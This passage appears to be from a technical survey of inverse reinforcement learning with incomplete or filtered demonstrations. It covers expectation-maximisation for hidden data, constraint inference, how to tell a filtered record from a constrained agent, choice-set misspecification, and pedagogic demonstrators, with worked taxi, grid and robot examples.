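The simplest treatment of a gap in inverse reinforcement learning is to match features over the visible parts only. Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, point out a flaw in this. If a feature occurs only out of sight, its gradient is zero, so the learner never finds out how much the agent cares about it. They instead adapt expectation-maximisation, a general method for hidden variables, to the maximum entropy model. It alternates between two steps:

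1. Using the current reward weights, calculate how probable each completion is given the visible part, and average the features over the completions.
2. Fit new weights to these averages as if the data were complete.

For the taxis, suppose the learner starts by guessing that p is 0.5. Under that guess, 75% of the taxis seen at the harbour took the motorway, as did 12.5% of those seen at the station. This makes 66 × 0.75 + 34 × 0.125 = 53.75 motorway trips, so the next guess is 0.54. The next two rounds give 0.56 and 0.58, and the guesses approach 0.6, the answer from the direct calculation.

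Bogert and colleagues first simulated a drone watching a fugitive cross a small grid, with forest hiding some of the squares. When the forest covered the same squares in every run, the error of their expectation-maximisation method fell to zero as the learner saw more runs, while the error from ignoring the gaps stayed well above zero. An earlier method by Bogert and Doshi also reached zero error, but it requires the same squares to be hidden in every run. Expectation-maximisation still worked when the forest changed between runs.

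In the second experiment, a robot arm learned from a person sorting 24 balls, half of them made of soft clay. Cameras recorded the person's movements but not the force of the grip. When the learning method ignored the hidden grip, the arm held every ball firmly and damaged 11. With Bogert and Doshi's earlier method, it damaged 5 and dropped 3. With expectation-maximisation, it damaged none and dropped one, as did a control whose data included the grip. Each method learned from a single demonstration, so the exact counts mean little, but ignoring the grip would be expected to cause damage. The learner could infer the grip only because its model included how long each action took, and actions with a gentle grip take longer on average.

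The method is not guaranteed to find the best reward. Bogert and colleagues use an approximation to make the problem tractable and restart from several random sets of weights, because a single run can settle on a poor solution. Arora (2023), in *Framework and Algorithms for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Imperfect Observations*, adds that such methods converge slowly, which is a problem when a robot has limited time to act. Arora's version updates the reward as new observations arrive and has a proof of convergence.

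### Computing the likelihood directly

Mai and colleagues avoid the alternation by calculating the sum over completions exactly. A road network has far too many routes to list, but their total probability follows from a set of linear equations. For a gap that starts at road segment u, let v(s) be the summed probability of all routes from u to s. Every such route either starts at s or arrives there from some other segment, so

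v(s) = 1[s = u] + Σ v(s′) × π(a|s′) × T(s|s′, a),

where 1[s = u] is 1 if s is the starting segment and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all segments s′ and actions a. If the taxi reappears at segment r, the gap contributes a factor of v(r) to the likelihood. A computer can solve the equations for all the gaps in trips to the same destination together, so the number of systems to solve does not grow with the number of gaps.

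v(s) is the expected number of visits to s, though Mai and colleagues describe it as the probability of reaching s. It can exceed 1 if drivers return to s. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (Suresh and Doshi, 2021) objects that the method assumes a network without cycles, which is rare in practice. This objection seems too strong if the length of the gap is unknown and the learner sees the rest of the trip, because each extra visit then belongs to a different possible route through the gap, and the sum should include it.

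Mai and colleagues tested their method on 1,832 taxi trips over a network of 7,288 road segments. They removed one continuous stretch, of random length and position, from the middle of each trip. They then scored each learned reward by the probability it gave to the complete trips. When each segment had less than a 40% chance of removal, their method did no better than using only the connected pieces. As that chance rose to 90%, their method became clearly the best of those they compared.

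Expectation-maximisation did worse than ignoring the gaps when the gaps were long. But Mai and colleagues had limited its search to completions of at most 5 or 8 steps to save time, so the learner could fill a gap only with a short route. That limit is itself a filter, and the result is evidence against the limit more than against expectation-maximisation in general. The test also provides little evidence about gaps with a cause, such as tunnels, because the researchers removed stretches regardless of which roads they contained.

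Suresh and Doshi also sum over the hidden part directly, but they add a prior over rewards and a model of sensor errors. They recorded 12 demonstrations of a person removing blemished onions from a conveyor belt. Someone occasionally walked in front of the camera, hiding about four states per demonstration, and the vision system was wrong about 30% of the time. A robot then sorted 50 artificial onions with each learned policy:

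| Method | Onions put in the bin | Of these, blemished | Blemished onions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sum | 25 | 23 | 7 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 26 | 16 | 9 |

Suresh and Doshi gave both methods the same model of sensor errors, so the comparison is fair in that respect, though it rests on only one trial per method. The direct sum was also more than ten times faster on this task. On a 4 × 4 grid with a hidden fugitive, it was slightly slower but more accurate.

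### Information that only the decision-maker had

A dataset can record every state and action but omit something the agent saw. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who always choose Treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B for the rest. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure but the dataset omits it, the doctors seem to prefer B and to choose wrongly a quarter of the time. A softmax model would put the log-odds of B at 1.1, which suggests a fairly noisy agent, although these doctors never make a mistake. Missing observations can thus make an agent look less rational than it is, while a filter that favours successes often has the opposite effect.

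Benac and colleagues estimate the least information that would have to be missing for the recorded actions to look nearly optimal, without trying to recover that information. Their method first fits one reward to all the trajectories, using only the recorded variables. It then keeps that reward fixed and gives each trajectory its own adjustments, which make particular actions more or less attractive in particular regions of the state space. A penalty keeps the adjustments small and few. The measure of missing information is the average size of the adjustments, added up over each trajectory.

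They first checked the measure on simulated navigation tasks, where the learner saw only the agent's position. When one hidden yes-or-no fact decided a single turn, the measure averaged 1.2. It averaged 1.1 when one fact decided two turns and 2.7 when a separate fact decided each turn. The measure therefore tracked the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions it affected.

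They then hid variables from a simulator of chemotherapy decisions and from real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure:

| Data | What the learner saw | Actions matched by the shared reward | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy simulator | All but the least predictive variable | 94% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 92% | 97% | 0.91 |
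| Chemotherapy simulator | Time only | 88% | 96% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive variables | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |

The better match is not strong evidence by itself, because the method fits each trajectory's adjustments to the same actions they are then used to explain. The sizes of the adjustments are more informative. In the intensive care data, adding weakly predictive variables barely changed the size, while adding all the recorded variables more than halved it. Sizes can't be compared across datasets, because they depend on the scale of the reward and on how many adjustments the method allows.

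The intensive-care data required sizeable adjustments even with every recorded variable included. The clinicians may have relied on information the database lacks, such as a patient's appearance. But Benac and colleagues assume the clinicians were nearly optimal, so their measure counts any real mistake as missing information. In the example of the two treatments, the dataset would look the same if the doctors had ignored blood pressure and given Treatment A to a random quarter of their patients. The hospital would have to record blood pressure to tell these explanations apart.

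## Reading absent trajectories as options the agent lacked

A driver who favours good routes should often take a quick one, so its absence from a long record needs an explanation. Suppose a model of taxi drivers predicts that 40% of trips will include a left turn at a certain junction. Under that model, the probability that none of 20 recorded trips includes the turn is about 1 in 27,000. If the turn is missing because a sign forbids it, that is useful to know, because a new driver with a different destination should avoid the turn too.

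Researchers call this constraint inference. The learner is usually given the reward and infers which restrictions on the agent would explain why the recorded behavior differs from what an unrestricted agent would do.

### Finding the constraint that best explains the record

Scobee and Sastry start from a nominal model, which describes an environment in general terms and may include things the agent can't do. A generic model of cars might allow speeds up to 500 km/h, for example, although a particular road has a limit of 100. A constraint C forbids a state, an action or a feature, and so rules out every trajectory that contains it. For a maximum entropy agent in a deterministic environment, with β absorbed into the reward, each remaining trajectory has probability

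P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C),

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over the trajectories that C allows. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so a constraint can make them more probable only by reducing Z(C). The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the largest share of the trajectories expected under the nominal model, without ruling out any demonstration.

At the junction, forbidding the left turn multiplies the probability of each recorded trip by 1/0.6, and of all 20 together by about 27,000. Suppose U-turns are also missing from the record, but the model assigned them a probability of only 2% per trip. Forbidding them multiplies the probability of the record by just 1.5, so the left turn is a much better candidate for an option the agent lacked.

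If the learner could forbid any combination of states and actions, the best fit would always be to forbid everything that never appears. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time:

1. Calculate how the agent would behave under the constraints found so far.
2. For each state, action and feature, calculate the share of trajectories that would include it at least once.
3. Leave out everything that occurs in a demonstration, and pick the candidate with the largest share.
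4. If adding it improves the match with the record by more than a threshold, keep it and go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.

This greedy procedure may miss the best combination of constraints, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the constraints chosen in two rounds rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair. The guarantee weakens with more rounds but never falls below 63%.

Scobee and Sastry measure the match by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded trajectories and the model's. In a deterministic environment, a new constraint reduces this divergence by −log(1 − m), where m is the share of currently expected trajectories that it rules out. The reduction is 0.51 for the left turn and 0.02 for the U-turn. They stop adding constraints when the best remaining candidate would reduce the divergence by less than 0.1, which means it would rule out less than about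 10% of the expected trajectories. This threshold does not depend on the number of demonstrations, which makes it risky for small records. If an agent takes some action in 15% of its trajectories, that action will be missing from all 10 of 10 demonstrations about one time in five, and the learner may then infer that it is forbidden.

The first test used a 9 × 9 grid, where simulated agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and preferred short paths. From 100 demonstrations, the method correctly found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and a forbidden state. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would hardly ever do that. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints fitted the demonstrations closely, but many of them were false.

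In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that the researchers had divided into one-foot squares. The method inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed part of the obstacle and included three squares that were free. Scobee and Sastry had learned the reward from walks across the same floor without the obstacle. This design also suits filtered demonstrations, because if the same process recorded both sets of walks, editing is an unlikely explanation for a gap that appears only in the walks with the obstacle.

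### Telling the forbidden from the merely untaken

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) argues that constraint inference tends to forbid whatever the expert did not do. A maximum entropy agent has some chance of visiting every state it can reach, so forbidding any state absent from the demonstrations improves the fit a little. The proposed remedy is to combine demonstrations of several tasks. A robot that has only watched people make toast can't tell whether the sink is off limits or just irrelevant to toast. If it also watches them wash up, it learns that the sink is allowed, but it can still infer that breaking plates is forbidden, because nobody does so in either task.

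Even so, Kim and colleagues' condition for identifying a constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, which would be 648 for a 9 × 9 grid with eight moves. They consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems. Instead, they prove that their method can find a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and, after enough training, violates the true constraint hardly more often than the expert does.

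The reward adds another ambiguity. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why most methods assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints. Suppose an agent with β = 1 would be reckless in 40% of runs. A fine of 5 units for recklessness lowers that rate to about 0.4%, so 100 runs will contain no reckless one about 64% of the time. The learner then can't tell the fine from a prohibition, although an agent facing a fine would be reckless again if the prize were large enough. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* relaxes the assumption of a known reward. It sorts demonstrators into groups and estimates separate preferences for each group but one set of constraints for all.

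*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method for inferring constraints from safe demonstrations alone. The method assumes that these demonstrations are locally optimal, meaning that no small permitted change would improve them. It learns a model of the environment's dynamics from the demonstrations and uses it to look for small changes that would have earned more reward. It treats these changes as forbidden, on the grounds that the expert would otherwise have made them. In simulated robot tasks, the paper reports more accurate constraints and safer behaviour than with earlier methods that learn from a fixed dataset, including one that also needs data from policies that may break the rules.

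### Why a filter can leave the same record

All of these methods attribute the gap to the agent. But suppose the drivers turn left whenever they like, and an editor deletes every trip with a left turn. For a maximum entropy agent in a deterministic environment, no amount of data can distinguish this record from the complete record of drivers who are not allowed to turn left.

This follows from the corrected likelihood derived earlier. Let G be the set of trajectories without a left turn. If the filter keeps only G, the probability of trajectory τ in the record is

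exp(βR(τ)) / Σ exp(βR(τ′)),

where the sum runs over G. A constrained agent that can choose only from G has the same distribution. In both cases the original distribution has been cut down to G and rescaled to add up to 1.

The two readings lead to very different predictions about the agent. In the earlier example, where an agent picks A or B and is then careful or reckless, deleting the reckless runs leaves A in 75% of the record. The agent is reckless in 40% of its runs if the record is filtered, but never if the agent is constrained.

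Adding more tasks does not help if the same reviewer filtered the demonstrations for all of them. A reviewer who deletes every video with a broken plate, whatever the cook was making, leaves exactly the pattern that Kim and colleagues look for.

The equivalence requires a strict filter. If the reviewer lets a fifth of the reckless runs through, the record contains violations, and Scobee and Sastry's method can no longer infer a ban. A learner that fits rewards would instead infer that the agent dislikes recklessness, equivalent to a penalty of 1.6/β.

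### How the equivalence depends on the agent

The equivalence does not hold for the step-wise softmax agent, because that agent plans ahead. In the A-or-B example, the path probabilities were 0.45 for careful and 0.05 for reckless after A, and 0.15 for careful and 0.35 for reckless after B. If each path's reward is the logarithm of its probability, a maximum entropy agent with β = 1 reproduces these probabilities exactly.

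A step-wise softmax agent judges each first action by the best path that follows it. With every option open, the best path after A is worth log 0.45 and the best after B is worth log 0.35, so it picks A with probability 0.45/0.80, or 56.25%. It is then careful 90% of the time after A and 30% after B. If a reviewer deletes the reckless runs, A's share of the record is

(0.5625 × 0.9) / (0.5625 × 0.9 + 0.4375 × 0.3) = 79.4%.

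If the agent can't be reckless and knows it, the best path after B is worth only log 0.15, so the agent picks A with probability 0.45/0.60, or 75%.

| Agent | A with all options open | A in the filtered record | A if the agent is constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Step-wise softmax, β = 1 | 56.25% | 79.4% | 75% |

The filtered agent valued B because it led to a reckless path, which the reviewer later deleted. The constrained agent could not take that path, so it did not value B for it. Removing options from the maximum entropy agent leaves the relative odds of the remaining trajectories unchanged. For the step-wise agent, removing an action preserves the relative odds only among the remaining actions at the same decision, and can change the odds of earlier actions.

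In practice this difference is hard to use. The learner would need about 400 recorded runs for the gap between 75% and 79.4% to reach two standard errors. To tell a filter from a constraint, it would also need to know β, because a constrained agent with β at 1.23 also picks A 79.4% of the time. Ranking policies doesn't require this, since Skalse and Abate prove that a learner who assumes a softmax agent can rank them even with the wrong β.

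An agent's record also depends on when it learns about the constraint. Suppose a maximum entropy agent plans as if recklessness were possible and discovers only at the second step that it isn't. It picks A half the time and is then always careful, so its record matches neither record in the table.

Randomness in the environment breaks the equivalence even for agents that maximise entropy. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend constraint inference to stochastic environments using the maximum causal entropy model. They derive a backward recursion for how much a constraint shrinks the agent's options. It resembles the recursion for keep rates, but takes the geometric average over what the environment may do next instead of the ordinary average.

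Suppose an agent would choose equally between a mountain road and a valley road. Depending on the weather, the mountain road is equally likely to be clear or blocked. The agent does nothing forbidden when it is clear, but takes a forbidden shortcut 90% of the time when it is blocked. A filter that deletes trips with shortcuts keeps 55% of the mountain trips, the arithmetic mean of 1 and 0.1. If it keeps every valley trip, mountain trips make up 0.55/1.55 of the record, or 35%. For a constrained agent, the geometric mean, √(1 × 0.1) or 0.32, replaces 0.55, so it chooses the mountain road only 24% of the time.

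McPherson and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid where one move in ten slipped in a random direction. The fifth constraint it added was real, but the sixth was false and lay at the edge of the area that the 100 demonstrations covered.

### Demonstrations that somebody has already sorted

Scobee and Sastry's method works only if every demonstration respects the constraints. They acknowledge this limitation and hope later work will remove the need to select successful demonstrations first. Until then, anyone whose log contains violations has to delete them before running the method, which may then infer the deletion rule as a constraint. If a technician removed the reckless runs in the A-or-B example, forbidding recklessness would reduce the divergence by 0.51, far above the threshold of 0.1.

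This may be what the technician wants. If the robot must never be reckless, the inferred constraint is right for the robot, even though the demonstrator broke it in 40% of runs. The result is harmful when the deletions had another purpose. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses Kim and colleagues' method to learn functions that keep a controller within safe states. If an editor had cut some harmless runs because they looked clumsy, these functions could block harmless actions.

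In their appendix on random environments, Scobee and Sastry treat the constraint as a filter. They assume that demonstrations respect the constraints because somebody chose which ones to provide, and they drop the runs in which bad luck would have led to a violation. The resulting formulas for actions and transitions have the same form as those derived earlier for a filtered record. Scobee and Sastry note that the formulas describe how the agent appears to behave in the selected runs, and that the environment has not changed.

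### Wrong assumptions about what the agent could do

A learner assumes the agent had fewer options than it did if it mistakes a filter for a constraint, and more if it overlooks a real constraint. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies how such mistakes affect the inferred reward. In its example, a shopper buys the flashier of two packs of peanuts, which costs more and contains fewer peanuts, because they didn't notice the other. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

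They classify the mistakes by how the robot's list of options differs from the person's and by whether the best option was really open to the person. To compare the classes, they simulated people choosing paths through four 20 × 20 grids containing lava. The simulated person demonstrated the best path on their own list, and the robot inferred a reward using a different list. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by acting on this inference instead of one based on the person's real list.

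| The robot's list of options | Best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

When the best option was open to the person, the mistakes did little harm on average. The robot became overconfident when its list of the person's options was too short and underconfident when the list was too long. Swapping the robot's list with the person's turns one mistake into the other, and Freedman and colleagues prove that the effects on regret cancel exactly if both versions are equally likely and the person would choose the same path from either list. There is no reason to expect real filters and constraints to be balanced in this way.

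The worst results came when the person lacked the best option and the robot's list also left out some options the person did have. The demonstration could then be the worst path on the robot's list. In one case the person had only two bad paths and picked the one with slightly less lava. Every other path on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long paths and lava. The average regret of 2.059 over 24 trials depends on a few such cases. The standard deviation was 6.4 and the maximum was 24.7, while the median regret was zero in every class.

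The robot also did badly under a more realistic bias, with a regret of 0.666. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, so they overlooked one that avoided the lava completely.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a long list of options. This is sensible advice for a filtered record, but the small regret for short lists is less reassuring here, because in their simulations the person always demonstrates the best path on their own list and the robot always sees it. If a filter deletes that path, the robot cannot notice that its list is too short, and may conclude that the agent's favourite option is impossible.

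In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe the opposite mistake. If a learner wrongly believes that an agent could have taken some action, it may infer that the agent strongly values not taking it. They warn of similar errors about what the agent knows and what it plans. For example, if somebody walks to a café that turns out to be closed, a learner that assumes the person knew it was closed may infer that they like walking.

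In their example about plans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days of waiting, a learner that models her as rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finishes it, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns roughly to its starting estimate. A learner that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring. If the recording had stopped on day six, the first learner would have had no evidence to revise its estimate.

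Accurate predictions do not rule out such errors. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* proves that even arbitrarily small errors in the model of the person can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. In its experiments, however, the reward error consistently fell as the model improved, so the worst case may be uncommon.

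Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from purchases. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) examines how households choose the deductible on car collision insurance, the part of a claim they pay themselves. Its model could explain the choices of more than three in four households only if those households had considered a limited set of the available deductibles. With limited sets, low levels of risk aversion were enough to explain the data.

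*A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, by Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, describes two main approaches. A researcher can average over the sets of options that each person might have had, which requires a model of how those sets arise, or compare only options that the person evidently had, such as products they bought on other occasions. The second approach suits a learner that can't tell a filter from a constraint. Any two routes in a driver's record were open to the driver and passed the filter. For a maximum entropy agent and a strict filter, their relative frequency therefore gives the right difference in reward whether the missing routes were filtered out or unavailable. The learner has to decide which explanation is correct only when it needs to infer something about the missing routes.

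### Evidence that separates a filter from a constraint

Known randomness in the environment can help distinguish filtering from a constraint on the agent. Suppose one car in ten skids on an icy road, but a record of 50 trips over it contains no skids. The chance of that is about 0.5%, so somebody has probably deleted the trips with skids. A constraint could have kept the drivers off the road, but it couldn't have made the road less icy. This test requires an independent estimate of the risk for these particular drivers, who may be unusually good on ice.

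The number of trips a filter would have had to delete is also evidence about whether there was one. If one route is worth 3 units more than another, an unconstrained driver with β = 1 takes it 95% of the time. Suppose all 100 trips in the record use the worse route. A filter could explain this only if it had removed about 2,000 trips, which is impossible if the taxi firm ran 300. If the driver were perfectly rational, no number of deletions could explain the record, because every trip would use the best route and deleting those trips would leave the record empty. Zhang and colleagues assume that demonstrations are optimal, which therefore helps to rule out a filter, but only by assuming away the noise that makes the two readings hard to separate.

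The most direct test is to change the filter. In the A-or-B example, an unconstrained agent would produce ten runs in a row without recklessness only 0.6% of the time. Ten runs that bypass the reviewer can therefore show whether the agent was constrained, which a million reviewed runs could not, as long as the agent behaves the same way when nobody is reviewing it.

An observer can also ask the agent or gather more demonstrations. Freedman and colleagues propose that a robot should check its list of options with the person when a choice looks implausible. A shopper could easily say whether they had seen the cheaper peanuts. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that actively gathers demonstrations to learn constraints more efficiently, and tests it on simulated vehicles and a real robot arm. New demonstrations help separate the two readings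 only if they don't pass through the old filter.

A record of attempts can be even more informative. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) consider robots carrying furniture together when only one knows about an obstacle. A "safety filter" here is software that changes a robot's intended action as little as necessary to keep it safe, so it alters the action rather than the record. The other robot sees both the intended action and the one carried out. It can infer the obstacle's direction from the direction of the change, and its distance from the software's limit on how fast a robot may approach. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a single observation can be enough to locate the obstacle, provided that the software intervened, the robot can move freely in the relevant directions, and the observer knows the obstacle's shape and size.

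For the taxis, the equivalent would be a log of every turn drivers tried to make, kept separately from the edited trips. Left turns that were completed in the log but are missing from the edited trips would suggest that the editor removed them, while attempts that ended at a barrier would suggest a constraint. Drivers who know about the barrier may never try the turn, but a complete log with no attempts would still rule out the editor as the reason left turns are missing.

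## Filters that depend on the agent's goal

An editor who keeps only successful trips can define success in different ways. If success means reaching the harbour, every recorded trip ends there whatever the driver wanted, so the destination is no evidence of the driver's goal. The destination does match the goal if the editor instead asks each driver where they were heading and keeps the trips that got there.

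The harbour editor's keep probability w(τ) depends only on the trajectory. If w also depends on the agent's goal, passing the filter is itself evidence about that goal, so w must stay in the numerator of the corrected likelihood.

### One run, two possible goals

Suppose an agent always ends at one of two places, X or Y. It ends at X with probability 0.6 if X is its goal, and with probability 0.5 if Y is. A learner considers the two goals equally likely and sees one recorded run, which ends at X. What the learner should conclude depends on the filter:

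| Filter | Probability that the goal is X |
|---|---|
| Keeps every run that ends at X, whatever the goal | 0.5 |
| Keeps runs regardless of goal and outcome | 0.545 |
| Keeps runs that reached the agent's own goal, and one in ten of the others | 0.91 |
| Keeps only runs that reached the agent's own goal | 1 |

A learner that ignores the filter gets 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or 0.545, in every case. The strictest filter would have removed this run if the agent's goal were Y, so the goal must be X.

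For the filter that lets one in ten of the other runs through, the learner needs to know what share of all runs the filter keeps under each goal. If the goal is X, the filter keeps 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 64% of runs, and 94% of those end at X. If the goal is Y, it keeps 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 55%, and only 9% of those end at X. The probability of X is therefore 0.94/(0.94 + 0.09), or 0.91. This assumes the agent kept going until a run passed. If the learner knows that the agent made exactly one run and that it passed, passing also slightly favours X, which raises the probability to 0.92.

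A goal-dependent filter can make a record far more informative. If the goal is X, one run from this filtered record gives, on average, as much evidence for X as about 100 unfiltered runs.

The learner has to be right about the filter. Suppose it assumes the strictest filter when the runs are unfiltered. An agent with goal Y ends at X half the time, and any such run makes the learner certain of the wrong goal. The opposite mistake does less damage. If the goal is X and the learner overlooks the strictest filter, it sees only runs that end at X. Each run multiplies its odds on X by 1.2, so its probability for X reaches 0.91 after 13 runs.

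### Demonstrators who choose what to show

A demonstrator who wants an observer to understand the task has a reason to filter their own behaviour. Ho and colleagues model this by starting from an agent that is only doing the task, with softmax probabilities P_do(τ|R) for each trajectory τ under reward R. An observer who assumes this model infers the reward by Bayes' rule:

P_obs(R|τ) = P_do(τ|R) × P(R) / Σ P_do(τ|R′) × P(R′).

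A demonstrator who is showing the task chooses trajectories that lead this observer to the right answer:

P_show(τ|R) = P_obs(R|τ)^α / Σ P_obs(R|τ′)^α,

where the sum runs over a finite list of candidate trajectories. At α = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as α grows they increasingly pick the clearest trajectory.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows walking on the pavement is acceptable and wants to find out whether walking on the grass is too. If the grass is acceptable, someone who is simply walking uses grass and pavement equally often. If it isn't, they always use the pavement. With equal priors, an observer who sees them on the pavement assigns a probability of 1/3 to the grass being acceptable. Someone who wants to show that the grass is acceptable therefore chooses it with probability 1/(1 + (1/3)^α), which is 75%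 at α = 1 and 90% at α = 2.

Filtering ordinary behavior can produce the same record as a demonstrator who is showing the goal. Suppose a person films ordinary walks and, whenever the grass is acceptable, keeps all the walks on grass but only a third of those on the pavement. Grass then makes up 75% of the record, as it does for a demonstrator with α = 1. In general, showing is equivalent to doing the task and then keeping each trajectory at a rate proportional to P_obs(R|τ)^α / P_do(τ|R). This rate depends on R, so the filter depends on the agent's goal.

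A learner that knows the demonstrator is trying to teach can learn from what the demonstrator avoided. After the demonstrator walks on the pavement, the learner's probability that the grass is acceptable falls to 1/5 if α = 1 and to 1/11 if α = 2.

In the three-goal experiment described earlier, people with a partner watching also swerved more often when the goal was in the lower right corner, although the model had predicted no difference there. They swerved in 0.83 trials on average, compared with 0.26 for people who only had to reach the goal. Ho and colleagues suggest that swerving may have signalled that the person was now heading directly for the goal.

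A second experiment, with 58 participants, used a grid with tiles in three colours. Participants knew which colours were safe, and lost 2 points for each step on an unsafe one. Those who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those whose moves would teach another person visited a wider range of safe colours and often looped back. The teaching group revisited 1.38 tiles on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group. Both groups earned about the same number of points.

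Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching. Overall, it recovered the true rewards more accurately from the teachers' routes. A learner can therefore benefit from a demonstrator's choice of what to show without modelling that choice.

### A likelihood for informative demonstrations

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a likelihood for a learner that knows a teacher chose its demonstrations. For a set of demonstrations D, it is

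P(D|R) ∝ exp(−c × gap(D, R)) × Π P(a|s, R).

The product is the standard softmax likelihood of the recorded actions. The gap is the difference between how informative D is and how informative a good teacher's demonstrations of R would have been. The constant c is how confident the learner is that the demonstrator is teaching. When c = 0, only the standard likelihood remains.

To calculate the gap for a candidate reward R, the learner takes these steps:

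1. Find the best policy under R, and the set of all rewards that would make the same policy best.
2. Find a small group of demonstrations that rules out every reward outside this set.
3. Take as many of these demonstrations as D contains, and compare how closely they and D pin down the set.

A good teacher needs few examples. In tests on 20 random 9 × 9 grids, Brown and Niekum's algorithm chose an average of 17 state–action pairs, and a learner given those pairs picked a wrong action in fewer than 1% of states.

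A row of orange, white and black cells illustrates the likelihood. One short demonstration on this row fits several policies, and a standard learner considers them all equally likely. A learner that expects the demonstrator to be teaching favours the policy of someone who likes orange and black equally and prefers both to white. A teacher who liked black best would have started at the far left and walked all the way to the right.

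The exponential term acts as a keep rate that depends on the reward. But Brown and Niekum state the likelihood only up to proportionality and give no counterpart to the divisor in the corrected likelihood. Leaving out the divisor changes the answer in the two-goal example only from 0.91 to 0.92, but in the example of the clerk's book, the correction consisted entirely of the divisor.

In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random rewards, the learner needed fewer demonstrations with the new likelihood than with the standard one. But the demonstrations came from the same algorithm that the learner used to judge them, so the test is weak evidence about learning from human teachers, who may have a different idea of what is informative.

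### Mistaking doing for teaching

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) argues that people make stronger and faster inferences when one person teaches and the other takes this into account, and that robots could do the same. Milli and Dragan examine what happens if the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. They call a person "literal" if the person is only doing the task and "pedagogic" if the person is teaching. A robot gets the same label as the kind of person it assumes.

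In the grass example, a pedagogic robot may assume that people always walk on the grass when it is acceptable. If a literal person chooses the pavement, which they do half the time, the robot becomes certain that the grass is off limits. A literal robot makes a milder mistake with a pedagogic person. When that person keeps to the pavement because the grass is off limits, the robot correctly infers that this is more likely, but still gives a probability of 1/3 that the grass is acceptable.

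Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. The pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic person, literal robot
3. literal person, literal robot
4. literal person, pedagogic robot

The proof compares neighbouring pairs. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. The second pair does at least as well as the third because a pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal person would. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth.

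They then tested the ranking on Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile data. As the theorem predicts, robots did significantly worse when they wrongly assumed that people were teaching than when they failed to recognise teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better.

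One reason may be that not everyone who is asked to teach does so. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people outside it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a teaching group in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. They acknowledge that this can't be the full explanation, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one.

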